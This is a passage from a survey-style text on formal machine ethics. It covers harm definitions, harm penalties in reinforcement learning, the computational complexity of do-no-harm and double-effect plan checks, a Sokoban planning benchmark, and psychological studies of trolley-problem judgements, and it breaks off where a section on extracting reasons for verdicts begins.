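Another of their objections concerns a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, then by definition the doctor has done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question. We should compare the drug with no drug to judge whether it harmed the patient, but compare a doctor's inaction with following the guidelines to judge whether she harmed a patient by failing to treat him.

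The default utility also needs a source. Beckers and colleagues discuss a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, they would say he harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, they would say he only failed to benefit the waiter. Only the default differs between the two cases. They regard this flexibility as a strength of their definition.

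Their definition can also classify a choice as harmful when it seems to have harmed no one. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. If the officer tries to rescue him, one enemy sniper will shoot the soldier, and if the officer does nothing, another will. He does nothing, and the second sniper kills the soldier. Halpern's definition allows us to hold fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot and then suppose that the officer attempted the rescue. The soldier then lives, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of his death and as a harm, even though the soldier would have died either way. Causal tracing had the same difficulty with the tram that hits the same man on either track.

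The do-no-harm test always compares a plan with shortened versions of itself, so the programmer does not have to choose a default. This is convenient, but using that comparison is also a moral choice. A nurse robot that leaves a prescribed injection out of its plan passes the test, although most of us would judge it by whether it followed the prescription.

### Harm penalties in learning agents

More recent work adds a harm penalty to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience or recorded data which actions bring the most reward. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives the example of four patients who each receive surgery or medication at each of two stages. Operating on everyone at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on average surgery leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would have. Using surgery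 at the first stage and medication at the second lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate to a quarter.

At each stage, Li and colleagues subtract β times the harm rate from the outcome. The harm rate is the proportion of people in a given state who would do worse with the chosen action than with a reference action. In the example, if we average over the patients and ignore discounting, the first policy scores 7.5 − β and the second 7.25 − 0.5β, so the second scores higher when β exceeds 0.5.

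Their method first estimates the harm rate for each decision in the data and adjusts the recorded outcomes to penalise harm. It then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes. They report that this reduced harm in simulations and kept outcomes relatively high. The agent still maximises a reward, but a counterfactual calculation determines where the penalties go, and someone has to repeat that calculation if the environment changes.

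The calculation needs information that the data don't contain. We see how a patient did after surgery or after medication, but never both, so we can't observe how closely the two results go together. Li and colleagues represent this by a correlation ρ, which the user has to supply. If results follow a normal distribution, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are those for the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then about 1% if ρ is 0.9, 24% if it is 0 and 30% if it is −0.9. The same data are consistent with all three figures. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ, which at least shows whether the choice of policy depends on it.

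Because they measure harm separately at each stage, their penalty can also miss harm that one action causes through a later one. Nobody is immediately worse off when the household robot switches off the power. The resident gets his shock two steps later, so the penalty falls on switching the power back on and not on switching it off, which led him to open the oven. The do-no-harm test replays the whole plan without one action or the other, so it finds that the shock depends on both.

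### Planning with incomplete information

None of these penalties tests whether a harm is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch an approach for POMDPs, which model agents with incomplete information. They calculate a state's reward by adding up a utility for each fact. A checker can then separate the good effects from the bad, and read the agent's intentions from goal states added to the model.

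The sketch doesn't explain how to decide whether one fact is a means to another when the agent is uncertain, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their formalization doesn't handle uncertainty. The pilot's case shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that he is in task B, where only the deaths of the civilians will end the war. Bombing leads to the same observations in both tasks, so his estimate stays at 30% however many missions he flies. An intelligence report could settle the question, but since the reward is the same in both tasks, an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to seek one.

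If we delete the deaths from the effects of the bomb, the probability that the war ends falls from 100% to 70%. The means test for plans with certain results checks whether the goal fails without the harm, and here it fails in three cases out of ten. We could forbid a plan whenever deleting a harm makes the goal any less likely, but then an agent that can't completely rule out task B would never be allowed to bomb the factory. We could instead set a threshold, or count the deaths as a means in proportion to the 30% chance that they are needed. The traditional doctrine gives no figure for either, since it is about agents who know what they need the harm for.

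## The cost of checking plans and of finding permissible ones

The do-no-harm test replays a plan once for every combination of actions that we could leave out, including none, so a plan of 20 actions takes 1,048,576 replays. A cleverer program might reach the same verdict without trying them all, so this count doesn't prove that the test is slow. To find out whether such a program could exist, we need complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them.

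### Tractable and intractable problems

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces the subject with the example of a customer at a salad bar. If she rates each ingredient separately and takes the ones she likes, she needs to look at each ingredient only once. But ingredients that taste good separately can be awful together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, she would have to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients and one combination a second, this would take about 34 years.

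Faster hardware helps less than we might expect. At a billion combinations a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke writes 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, three larger classes matter here:

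- NP: whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof of this that a program can check in polynomial time.
- co-NP: whenever the answer is no, there is such a proof.
- PSPACE: a program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

PSPACE includes NP and co-NP, because a program can try every possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that the complete problems of all three classes are intractable, and that those of PSPACE are harder than those of NP and co-NP, but nobody has proved either claim.

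### Checking a given plan

Lindner and colleagues classify the problem of checking a given plan against each of their principles:

| Principle | What the program has to rule out | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | An action in the plan with a negative utility | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | A shortened version of the plan that avoids one of its harms | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | A way of deleting a harmful effect that makes the goal fail | co-NP-complete |
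| Double effect | The same, along with four quick checks | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | Any sequence of actions that avoids one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | Any sequence of actions that leads to a higher total utility | PSPACE-complete |

A program can check a plan for forbidden actions by reading through it once. The do-no-harm test is in co-NP because whenever a plan fails, there is a short proof, which is a list of actions to leave out. Replaying the plan once without those actions confirms that the harm disappears. We know of no equally short proof that a plan passes.

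The last two principles are harder to check because they compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done, and an alternative can be far too long to write down. Suppose a flood is coming, and a robot can stop it by turning on all 20 switches in a row. It can turn on a switch only when every switch to the right of it is already on, and doing so turns all of those off again. If all the switches start off, the sequence that proves the robot could have prevented the flood has 1,048,575 steps, even though the task has only 20 actions and a few variables. A program can still search for such a sequence without much memory, because it never has to store the whole sequence at once.

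Lindner and colleagues prove that the utilitarian check is as hard as planning itself. Deciding whether a planning task has a plan is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. They take any such task and add two facts, each with a utility of 1. The agent can make the first fact true at any time, but the second only after reaching the original goal. A plan that makes only the first fact true has a total utility of 1, which is the best possible unless the original task has a solution, in which case the agent could get 2. Any fast method for checking whether this plan is the best would therefore also be a fast method for checking whether the original task has a solution.

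Their proof for the Asimovian principle is similar. They take a task with a single goal fact, assign a utility of −1 to the goal being false, and ask whether the agent may do nothing. If the goal is false at the start, doing nothing is impermissible exactly when some plan reaches the goal. The printed proof has "permissible" at one point where it should have "impermissible", but this doesn't affect the result, since answering one question also answers the other.

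The causal tests are easier in this sense than checking whether a plan is the best overall. Calculating a plan's total utility is easy, and the last condition of double effect requires nothing more. The utilitarian principle is harder to check because it compares that total with the total of every state the agent could have reached. Even the short alternatives far outnumber the shortened versions of the plan. A robot with ten available actions can try 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, but a 20-step plan has only about a million versions with some steps left out.

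Even the co-NP-complete checks can be slow, because every known method for co-NP-complete problems, as for PSPACE-complete ones, takes exponential time in the worst case. The classes also describe only the hardest cases, so a utilitarian check may well finish first in a particular task.

### Why the do-no-harm test is hard

To show that no clever shortcut is likely, Lindner and colleagues turn a well-known logic puzzle into a question about plans. The puzzle, called 3SAT, consists of several clauses, each of which offers three alternatives. We have to decide whether we can make every clause true by choosing which variables are true and which are false. For example:

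(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z)

We can solve this puzzle by making x false and the other two true. In general, 3SAT is NP-complete.

The corresponding planning task has the variables x, y, z, c₁, c₂, g and b, which are all false at the start. The goal is g, and the only harm is "b = false", with a utility of −1. The plan has seven actions:

1. "Set x" makes x true.
2. "Set y" makes y true.
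3. "Set z" makes z true.
4. "Check 1" makes c₁ true if the first clause is true.
5. "Check 2" makes c₂ true if the second clause is true.
6. "G" makes g true. If c₁ and c₂ are both true, it also makes b true.
7. "B" makes b false.

The plan always ends in the harm because of its last action. Here is what happens if we leave some of the actions out:

| Actions left out | x, y, z | Clauses true | b after "G" | b at the end |
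|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true, true, true | First only | false | false |
| "B" | true, true, true | First only | false | false |
| "Set x" | false, true, true | Both | true | false |
| "Set x" and "B" | false, true, true | Both | true | true |
| "Set x", "set y", "set z" and "B" | false, false, false | Second only | false | false |

Avoiding the harm requires leaving out "B", and "G" must also have made b true, which happens only if the remaining "set" actions solve the puzzle. Six of the 128 possible combinations avoid the harm, one for each solution. The plan is therefore impermissible.

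The same construction works for any 3SAT puzzle, and the plan is impermissible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast program for the do-no-harm test would therefore let us solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, and so every problem in NP. If a puzzle has no solution, the harm remains in every replay and the plan is permissible. A three-variable puzzle needs all eight possible clauses to have no solution, which gives a plan of 13 actions and 8,192 combinations.

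The printed proof contains two slips, which also appear in the workshop version. It has both "G" and "B" make b false, so b could never become true and every plan built this way would pass. "G" has to make b true, as in the example. The proof also concludes that deciding impermissibility is co-NP-hard, but the construction shows that it is NP-hard. Deciding permissibility is therefore co-NP-hard, so the theorem is still correct.

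The difficulty comes from the way the effects of later actions depend on earlier ones. It doesn't come from the skipping rule, because none of the seven actions has a precondition, or from exogenous events, because the task has none.

### The means test is usually quicker

Lindner and colleagues only sketch the proof for the do-no-instrumental-harm principle. Because the means test deletes effects rather than actions, they use the harmful effects to trigger events that set the puzzle's variables.

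We can probably fill in the details with a construction like their toggle switch. Suppose several actions each make the same harmful fact true, and an event after each action makes a different variable true and then resets the harmful fact. We can choose which variables become true by deleting the harmful effect from some of the actions. Later actions check the clauses, and we can arrange for the goal to fail if a deletion solves the puzzle.

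For double effect, the goal has a utility of 2 and the harm a utility of −1, so the total is positive. The plan also meets all the other conditions, so the verdict depends only on the means test.

The two tests are in the same complexity class, but in practice they can take very different amounts of time. The do-no-harm test has to consider every action in the plan, while the means test has to consider only the actions that have a certain harmful effect. If a 20-action plan ends with pushing a man off a bridge, the means test needs only one deletion. If we also delete harms from events, as the loop case requires, we have to count the events that cause the same harm, but there will usually be few of these too. The means test is slow only when a plan causes the same harm many times.

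For a single decision in HERA, the cost is lower still, because the number of tests grows only with the number of consequences.

### Searching for a permissible plan

A robot needs to find a plan before it can check one. For some principles, finding a permissible plan is no harder than ordinary planning. For example, we can satisfy the deontological principle by removing the forbidden actions before the search begins. We can't do the same for the do-no-harm principle, because whether an action causes harm depends on the rest of the plan.

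Benninger built a search for plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle by modifying Fast Downward, a widely used planning program. His method is a version of A*, a standard search algorithm that builds plans one action at a time. A* always continues with the unfinished plan that has the lowest estimated total cost. Benninger adds a penalty for harm to this estimate:

f(n) = g(n) + w × m(n) + h(n)

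Here n is an unfinished plan together with the state it has reached, g(n) is its cost so far, and h(n), called a heuristic, estimates the remaining cost. The new term m(n) measures avoidable harm and has weight w. To calculate it, the program counts how many of the harms in the current state each shortened version of the plan would have avoided, and takes the highest count.

The penalty only changes the order in which the program considers plans. Whenever a plan reaches the goal, the program still runs the full do-no-harm test and rejects the plan if it fails.

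The do-no-harm principle allows harm that a later action undoes, so Benninger keeps unfinished plans that have caused avoidable harm and considers them later. He suggests changing the principle to forbid temporary harm as well, partly because the program could then discard these plans for good, which would be faster.

The penalty may keep the program from finding the lowest-cost permissible plan. Suppose one permissible plan has a cost of 10 but causes a temporary harm, and another has a cost of 12 and causes none. With a weight of 10, the estimate for the first plan rises to about 20 while the harm lasts, so the program finishes the second plan first and returns it.

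Benninger also claims that his program always finds a permissible plan if there is one. In his proof, he assumes this for A*, but A* normally keeps only the lowest-weight path to each state. That works in ordinary planning, where only the state matters. Under the do-no-harm principle, however, two plans can reach the same state and get different verdicts.

Suppose a crate is blocking a resident's door. A robot on a short route pushes the crate away from the door on its way out and back against the door on its way home. On a longer route, it never touches the crate. Both plans end in the same state, but only the short one is impermissible, because the robot could have left out the last push. If the program kept only the shorter plan for this state, it would reject that plan and never check the longer one. To guarantee that it finds a permissible plan when one exists, the program must therefore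 keep several plans for the same state, which takes more time and memory.

### Three ways to calculate the harm

Calculating m(n) exactly takes a lot of computation because the program has to replay every shortened version of every unfinished plan. Benninger tries two ways to reduce the work.

The first is an approximation that counts all the harms in the current state, whether or not the agent caused them. It needs no replays until a plan reaches the goal. It also steers the search towards plans that prevent harm, which the do-no-harm principle doesn't require.

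The second is exact but avoids replaying plans from the beginning. The program stores the final states of all the shortened versions of a plan. When it adds an action, it computes two new states from each stored one, one in which the agent performs the action and one in which the agent waits. The number of stored states therefore doubles with every action.

Many of these states are identical. For the household robot's plan to repair the lamp, the eight combinations lead to only five different final states. Benninger suggests merging identical states as future work, and this could save more than he indicates. After merging, the program never stores more states than the task has. The lamp task has 12, so even for a plan of 30 actions the program would store at most 12 states at a time, instead of over a billion. The hardness result still holds, because each additional true-or-false variable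 doubles the number of states. But with merging, the do-no-harm test is slow only if the plan is long and the task has many variables.

### The benchmark

Benninger tested his program on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. In his version, the player can kill a cat by walking or pushing a crate onto its square, and a train crashes if there is a crate on the track when it passes. There are four problems:

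- In Problem 1, the player has to push a crate onto the track to get past, and must push it one square further to avoid a crash.
- Problem 2 adds a cat and a train crash that the player can't prevent.
- In Problem 3, the player needs a much longer plan to avoid killing the cat.
- Problem 4 adds an unavoidable crash to Problem 3.

The table shows plan lengths and search times in seconds when the heuristic gives no guidance. Each search had a one-hour limit.

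| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the cheapest plan | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Actions in the permissible plan found | 10 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| Ordinary A*, ignoring harm | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Exact penalty | 0.571 | 4.400 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Exact penalty, stopping at the first avoidable harm | 0.009 | 3.523 | 0.321 | over 3,600 |
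| Exact penalty with stored states | 9.314 | 8.143 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Approximate penalty | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.168 | 744 |
| No penalty, testing only finished plans | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.216 | 851 |

Benninger's figures show that all three methods with an exact penalty ran out of time on Problem 4, although he writes that most of his methods found the best permissible plan for all four problems.

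The simplest method, which searches without any penalty and tests each plan that reaches the goal, did surprisingly well. In Problem 4 it tested 4,674 finished plans, but most took almost no time to reject. The program first replays a plan with all its actions left out, and if the cat survives, the plan fails the test. Only the permissible plan at the end needs every replay. A search with an exact penalty does worse because it also tests unfinished plans, and many of these are permissible so far and therefore need every replay.

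The permissible plans for Problems 3 and 4 both have 22 actions, but Problem 4 took thousands of times longer. In Problem 3, the final state contains no harm, so the plan passes without any replays. In Problem 4, the final state contains the train crash. The player couldn't have prevented it, but the program has to replay 4,194,304 versions of the plan to establish this. If it spent nearly all its time on these replays, it ran roughly 5,000 a second. At that speed, checking a plan of 30 actions would take two and a half days, and one of 40 actions about seven years.

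This would be a serious problem outside a puzzle game, because a realistic model will nearly always contain some harm that the agent can't prevent, such as a distant famine. We could avoid many replays by first checking whether any action in the plan affects something that the harm depends on. If none does, every replay will contain the harm, so there is no need to run them.

We could also avoid generating most of the rejected plans. A plan can't pass if it ends in a harm that would be absent if the agent did nothing. We could therefore run the task once without any actions, see which harms occur, and add the absence of all other harms to the goal. An ordinary planner would then search for a way round the cat from the start. Benninger found that a standard heuristic that ignores harm often slowed the search because it kept directing it to the short route over the cat. If the goal included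 the cat's survival, the heuristic could guide the search away from that route.

### How the wording of an action affects the test

Fast Downward turns each general action into many specific ones. "Move right" becomes one action for moving from the first square to the second, another from the second to the third, and so on. This has no effect on ordinary planning, but it can change the result of a test that works by leaving actions out.

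In Benninger's example, one crate is on a railway track, and a train will pass at time 3. The player moves right twice and pushes another crate up onto the goal square. If we leave out the first move, the program also skips the second, because that move is specifically from the second square to the third and the player is still on the first. Nothing prevents the crash, and the plan passes the test. We might have expected the player to move right once and push the crate off the track, which would have prevented the crash.

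Benninger rewrote the actions so that "move right" works from any square, and the program then rejected this plan and found another. But Fast Downward took 32.9 seconds to translate the new version, compared with 0.07 seconds for the original, and would have needed hours for the harder problems. He therefore ran the benchmark on the original version, even though the program can miss avoidable harm when using it.

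He regards the stricter verdict as correct, but this is doubtful. The crate was on the track from the beginning, so the train would also have crashed if the player had done nothing. The plan fails only because an altered version of it, in which the player pushes the wrong crate, happens to clear the track. Under this verdict, the player may do nothing while the train crashes but may not move the other crate. Tracing the causes of the crash would avoid this result, because the crate was already on the track in the initial state.

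Longer plans make such accidents more likely because they have more shortened versions, which raises the chance that one avoids some harm by luck. A plan with 20 actions has about a million shortened versions, most of which no sensible agent would carry out. Trying every combination therefore leads to mistaken verdicts as well as requiring a lot of computation.

### Proving that an action is permissible

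Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a statement, instead of replaying plans. Their logic includes first-order logic, which can express general statements about all objects of some kind. They argue that expressing double effect requires first-order logic as well as operators for beliefs and intentions.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always settle whether a statement in first-order logic follows from others. If the statement has a proof, a systematic search will eventually find it, but if it has none, the search may never end. Problems of this kind are called undecidable, and more time or memory doesn't make them solvable.

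This is a particular problem for double effect, because two of its conditions are that the action can't be proved to be forbidden and that the agent can't be proved to intend a bad effect. To check them, a program would have to establish that no proof exists, which in general it can't do. It could stop after a set time and assume that there is none, but it might then approve a forbidden action because the proof was too long to find.

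The theorem prover, ShadowProver, is designed to be fast without producing contradictions. One existing approach treats "the agent believes that…" as an ordinary property, which is fast but can lead to inconsistencies. Another writes out all the rules of proof in first-order logic, which is accurate but extremely slow. ShadowProver alternates between two steps. It replaces each statement about beliefs, intentions and similar states with a simple symbol and runs an ordinary first-order prover. Then it applies the special rules for beliefs and intentions to the original statements. This makes proofs faster to find, but the logic remains undecidable.

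The simpler rule for STRIPS plans takes only polynomial time, but it gets such simple cases wrong that its speed is of little use.

Logic can also be used to generate plans. In a later paper, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia extend the event calculus so that an agent can plan omissions as well as actions. A SAS+ planning task, by contrast, represents failing to warn someone and merely waiting as the same empty action.

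### Are moral machines impossible?

Stenseke examines problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and finds most intractable and some undecidable. He gives several reasons, including the number of possible plans, reasoning about uncertain causes, other agents' strategies and the difficulty of learning. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

A "perfect" machine would have to find the right answer in every case, including tasks built from logic puzzles. Checking a household robot's ten-action plan needs only 1,024 replays, which would take a fifth of a second at the speed of Benninger's program. The hardness results don't rule out a robot that tests all its short plans correctly and never makes long ones.

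They do matter when a robot needs a long plan and has little time, as in Stenseke's example of a self-driving ambulance. He describes a trade-off between the best answer and one that is good enough. We could shorten the do-no-harm test by leaving out no more than two actions at a time. A plan of 20 actions would then need 210 replays instead of about a million. The shorter test would never reject a plan that the full test permits, because any harm it finds avoidable is avoidable under the definition. But it would approve some plans that the full test rejects, such as a cooking robot's plan to put peanut oil in three dishes for a guest with an allergy.

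A cautious designer might treat a plan as impermissible until the full test is complete. The ambulance would then stay where it was while the program checked the combinations. The do-no-harm principle permits this delay, even though the patient might die during it.

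## Comparing the verdicts with human judgement and explaining them

Lindner and colleagues test their principles on the switch and footbridge cases partly because most people's answers to them are well known. A program that permits pulling the switch and forbids pushing the man agrees with most people. But the two cases differ in several ways. The man on the footbridge is a means to saving the five, and the bystander also has to physically push him. Psychologists change one difference at a time to find out which one people respond to.

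### What people respond to

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three possible influences on moral judgement: whether the agent acts or lets something happen, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent touches the victim. They wrote six pairs of scenarios for each influence, 18 in total, and the scenarios in each pair differed only in that respect. On a website, 332 people rated each scenario from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

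Four of the scenarios involve a runaway boxcar that threatens five people:

| Agent | What the agent does | Harm | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis | Pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it | Side effect | No |
| Evan | Pulls a lever that drops a man in front of the boxcar to slow it | Means | No |
| Frank | Pushes a man in front of the boxcar to slow it | Means | Yes |
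| Jeff | Leaves a lever alone that would stop a man from falling in front of the boxcar, so that he slows it | Means, by omission | No |

On average, people rated Dennis's action 0.50 points more permissible than Evan's, and Evan's 1.07 points more permissible than Frank's. So about two thirds of the gap between Dennis and Frank comes from the push, and a third from using the man as a means.

The other pairs gave more even results. These are the differences in rating across the six pairs for each influence:

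| Comparison | Average | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission over action | 0.89 | 0.26 | 1.69 |
| Side effect over means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 1.12 |
| No contact over contact | 0.47 | 0.10 | 1.07 |

All the differences were in the expected direction, and all except the smallest one among the contact pairs were statistically significant. The participants were volunteers, and a quarter of them had studied some moral philosophy.

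People therefore distinguish means from side effects when nothing else changes. But the means test gives Evan and Frank the same verdict, while people think Frank's action is clearly worse. The planning version of double effect could reflect this difference only through the utility of the action, for example by giving "push" −1 and "pull lever" 0. Even then, it would forbid both actions without rating Frank's as worse, because a plan either passes or fails.

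The tests are also more lenient on omissions than people are. Jeff does nothing, so his plan automatically satisfies the do-no-harm principle and has no effects for the original means test to delete. Participants rated his omission only 0.70 points more permissible than Evan's action.

### How many people draw the distinction

Average ratings don't show how many people would permit an action. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked a yes-or-no question instead. About 5,000 people from 120 countries, most of them English-speaking, took part through the same website. The analysis used only the first dilemma each person saw, because judging one dilemma can affect how people judge the next.

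| Agent | What the agent does | Harm to the one person | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turns a train onto a side track | Side effect | 89% |
| Frank | Shoves a heavy man in front of the train | Means | 11% |
| Oscar | Throws a switch | Side effect | 72% |
| Ned | Throws a switch | Means | 56% |

The Denise and Frank cases correspond to the switch and footbridge cases. Hauser and colleagues point out that the gap of 78 percentage points between them may not be due to double effect alone, because Frank touches his victim and creates a new threat, while Denise redirects an existing one. They designed the Oscar and Ned cases to differ only in whether hitting the one person is what saves the five. The gap between these two cases is 16 points.

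Hauser and colleagues conclude that people use the principle of double effect. The result supports this only in that people are more reluctant to permit a harm when it is a means. Double effect, strictly applied, forbids what Ned does, yet most people permitted it.

Double effect permits Oscar's choice and forbids Ned's. Different people judged the two cases, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, between 72 − 56 = 16% and 44% (the proportion who rejected Ned's choice) would give both of these answers. So fewer than half of the participants would agree with double effect on both cases.

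Agreement with the majority is a poor way to choose between definitions. Ned's case has the same causal structure as Thomson's looping track, which the original means test permits only because an event does the killing. The test therefore permits Ned's case too, and matches the majority in all four cases. If we repair it so that it counts the harm as a means, it no longer matches the majority's verdict on Ned, so going by the survey alone we would keep the faulty version.

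Hauser and colleagues also compared participants by gender, age, education, ethnicity, religion and nationality to see whether any group did not show the pattern. They found little variation, though they acknowledge that their sample covered a limited range of people.

### A moral grammar

John Mikhail, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, has proposed that people make such judgements with a "moral grammar". Speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. Similarly, he thinks, people unconsciously work out the structure of an action, including what is a means and what is a side effect, and apply rules to it. According to *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017), one rule in his theory prohibits intentional battery as a means, and another, double effect, governs battery as a side effect.

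Battery is a legal term for unlawful contact with a person's body, which includes hitting someone with a tram. The term matters for the problem of closeness because the bystander on the footbridge can say she doesn't need the man to die, but can hardly say she doesn't need the tram to hit him. A modeller who followed Mikhail would add a fact such as "man = hit by tram" and give it a negative utility. If the tram stops only because it hits him, the means test then forbids the push even when his death is a separate fact.

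Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) defend a similar view in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*. They hold that all humans have a moral faculty that produces judgements from the causes and consequences of actions. They model their research on Noam Chomsky's work on language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* calls this research programme perhaps the most influential account that combines innate and cultural factors.

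The main evidence for an unconscious rule is that people have trouble explaining their own answers. Cushman and colleagues showed participants pairs of scenarios that they had judged differently and asked them why. They then counted how many of the 526 usable answers named a difference that could account for the judgements:

| Response | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
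|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient justification | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Was unsure how to justify the judgements | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a mistake, or assumed facts not in the scenarios | 10% | 29% | 32% |

To explain their judgements about means and side effects, some people said they had pressed the wrong button. Others assumed the harm would not happen, although the scenario stated that it would. Cushman and colleagues think some of these explanations were made up on the spot, because people gave them more often for some kinds of scenario pairs than for others. In the 2007 survey, too, most participants failed to give a justification that fitted their judgements.

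A rival account from Joshua Greene and his colleagues puts more weight on emotion. They propose that an emotional system in the brain, which tends to forbid harmful acts, competes with a calculating one that favours saving more lives. They distinguish "personal" dilemmas, which engage the emotions more, from "impersonal" ones. The large effect of contact in the boxcar cases fits this account quite well, although Cushman and colleagues note that a dilemma can be personal in Greene's sense without physical contact, and vice versa.

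Neither account explains all the results alone. An aversion to pushing people can't explain why participants judged Evan more harshly than Dennis, or Ned more harshly than Oscar, since none of them touches anyone. A rule about means can't explain why participants judged Frank more harshly than Evan. Hauser and colleagues accept that emotions and an unconscious analysis of the action may both contribute.

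These experiments also do not show that people reason the way a planner does. Someone could be sensitive to the difference between means and side effects without imagining the plan with the harm deleted. Cushman and colleagues explicitly make no assumption about the psychological mechanism.

Causal structure may also explain why the order of the dilemmas matters. Judging one dilemma often changes people's answer to another, but the effect can disappear when the order is reversed. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) attribute this asymmetry to the dilemmas' causal structure and to how people would judge each dilemma on its own.

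### Which dilemmas feel difficult

Kuhnert and colleagues used causal agency models to predict how hard people would find a decision. Their prediction depends on whether one option dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the overloaded boat case, throwing the biggest man overboard dominates doing nothing, because he dies either way and throwing him saves the other three. Pulling the lever in the switch case doesn't dominate doing nothing, because the man it kills would otherwise have lived. Kuhnert and colleagues therefore expected people to find the boat case easier.

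They also used a case in which doctors can save a pregnant woman or her triplets, which has the same structure as the switch case. Sixty people saw the dilemmas in pairs and chose the harder decision in each pair, assuming that they should aim to save lives:

| Pair | Which was harder |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and switch | 30 chose each |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 chose pregnancy, 22 the boat |
| Switch and boat | 44 chose the switch, 16 the boat |

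The choices follow the prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kuhnert and colleagues report the 38 to 22 split as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052. When participants then rated on a slider how much harder their chosen dilemma was, the ratings didn't differ significantly. The boat was also the only dilemma of its kind in the comparison, so something else about it could have made it feel easier.

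The experiment also tests a different part of the theory. It concerns whether the victim would have died anyway, which matters for the do-no-harm test, but it does not address means and side effects. Finding a decision easy is also different from thinking it right. The instruction to aim to save lives removed one of the main reasons someone might refuse to throw the man overboard.

### Robots as agents

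All of these dilemmas were about human agents. Kuhnert and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Malle, Scheutz and others, who argue that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. If so, a program that matched human judgements about Denise and Frank could still do what people would not want a robot to do.

How a robot presents its decision may also affect how people judge the robot. Hanna Stellmach and Lindner ran a pilot study in which 80 people watched a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. The robot sounded certain in one version and expressed uncertainty in the other. Participants who didn't already know the dilemma seemed to blame the uncertain robot more for the same action. Uncertainty had less effect on how wrong they thought the action was, and no significant effect on their general impression of the robot.

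This finding is awkward for a system like HERA, which can represent uncertainty about moral values. If it holds up in a larger study, a robot that reports its uncertainty will attract more blame than one that hides it.

### What people judge and what is right

If a program agreed with most people in every case, its designers would have captured a widespread pattern of judgement. That pattern could still be morally wrong, and the experiments give reasons to doubt that it is correct.

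Physical contact is the clearest example. A program that matched people's ratings as closely as possible would have to treat pushing a man by hand as much worse than dropping him through a trapdoor. Yet Cushman and colleagues found that participants who noticed the role of contact were relatively unwilling to endorse the distinction as morally valid. The program would copy a distinction that many of the people it learned from would reject on reflection.

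It is less clear what people would make of the distinction between means and side effects, because so few of them could state it. A defender of double effect could say that people are following a sound principle they have never put into words. A critic could say that if people still deny any difference after seeing the two cases side by side, their judgements don't justify building that difference into a machine.

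Philosophers use judgements about cases as evidence, so surveys have some bearing on their arguments. Hauser and colleagues note that philosophers have based principles on their own intuitions about trolley cases, and that a large survey can test whether other people share them. If they do, the intuitions are not peculiar to philosophers. But even though 89% of respondents judged that Denise may turn the train, we would still have to answer Thomson's argument to refute her later view that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

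Agreement also matters in practice, because people who share a house with a robot need to anticipate what it will do, and this is easier if its verdicts resemble their own. Where they differ, the robot has to be able to explain its verdict.

### Extracting reasons from a principle

A program has an advantage over the participants in these studies, because we can derive its reasons from the formula that produced its verdict. Lindner and Möllney built such a method for HERA. They define two main kinds of reason:

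- A **sufficient reason** is a smallest set of true facts that guarantees the verdict, whatever else is the case.
- A **necessary reason** is a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been different.

In logic, these correspond to the prime implicants and prime implicates of a formula. The program finds them as follows:

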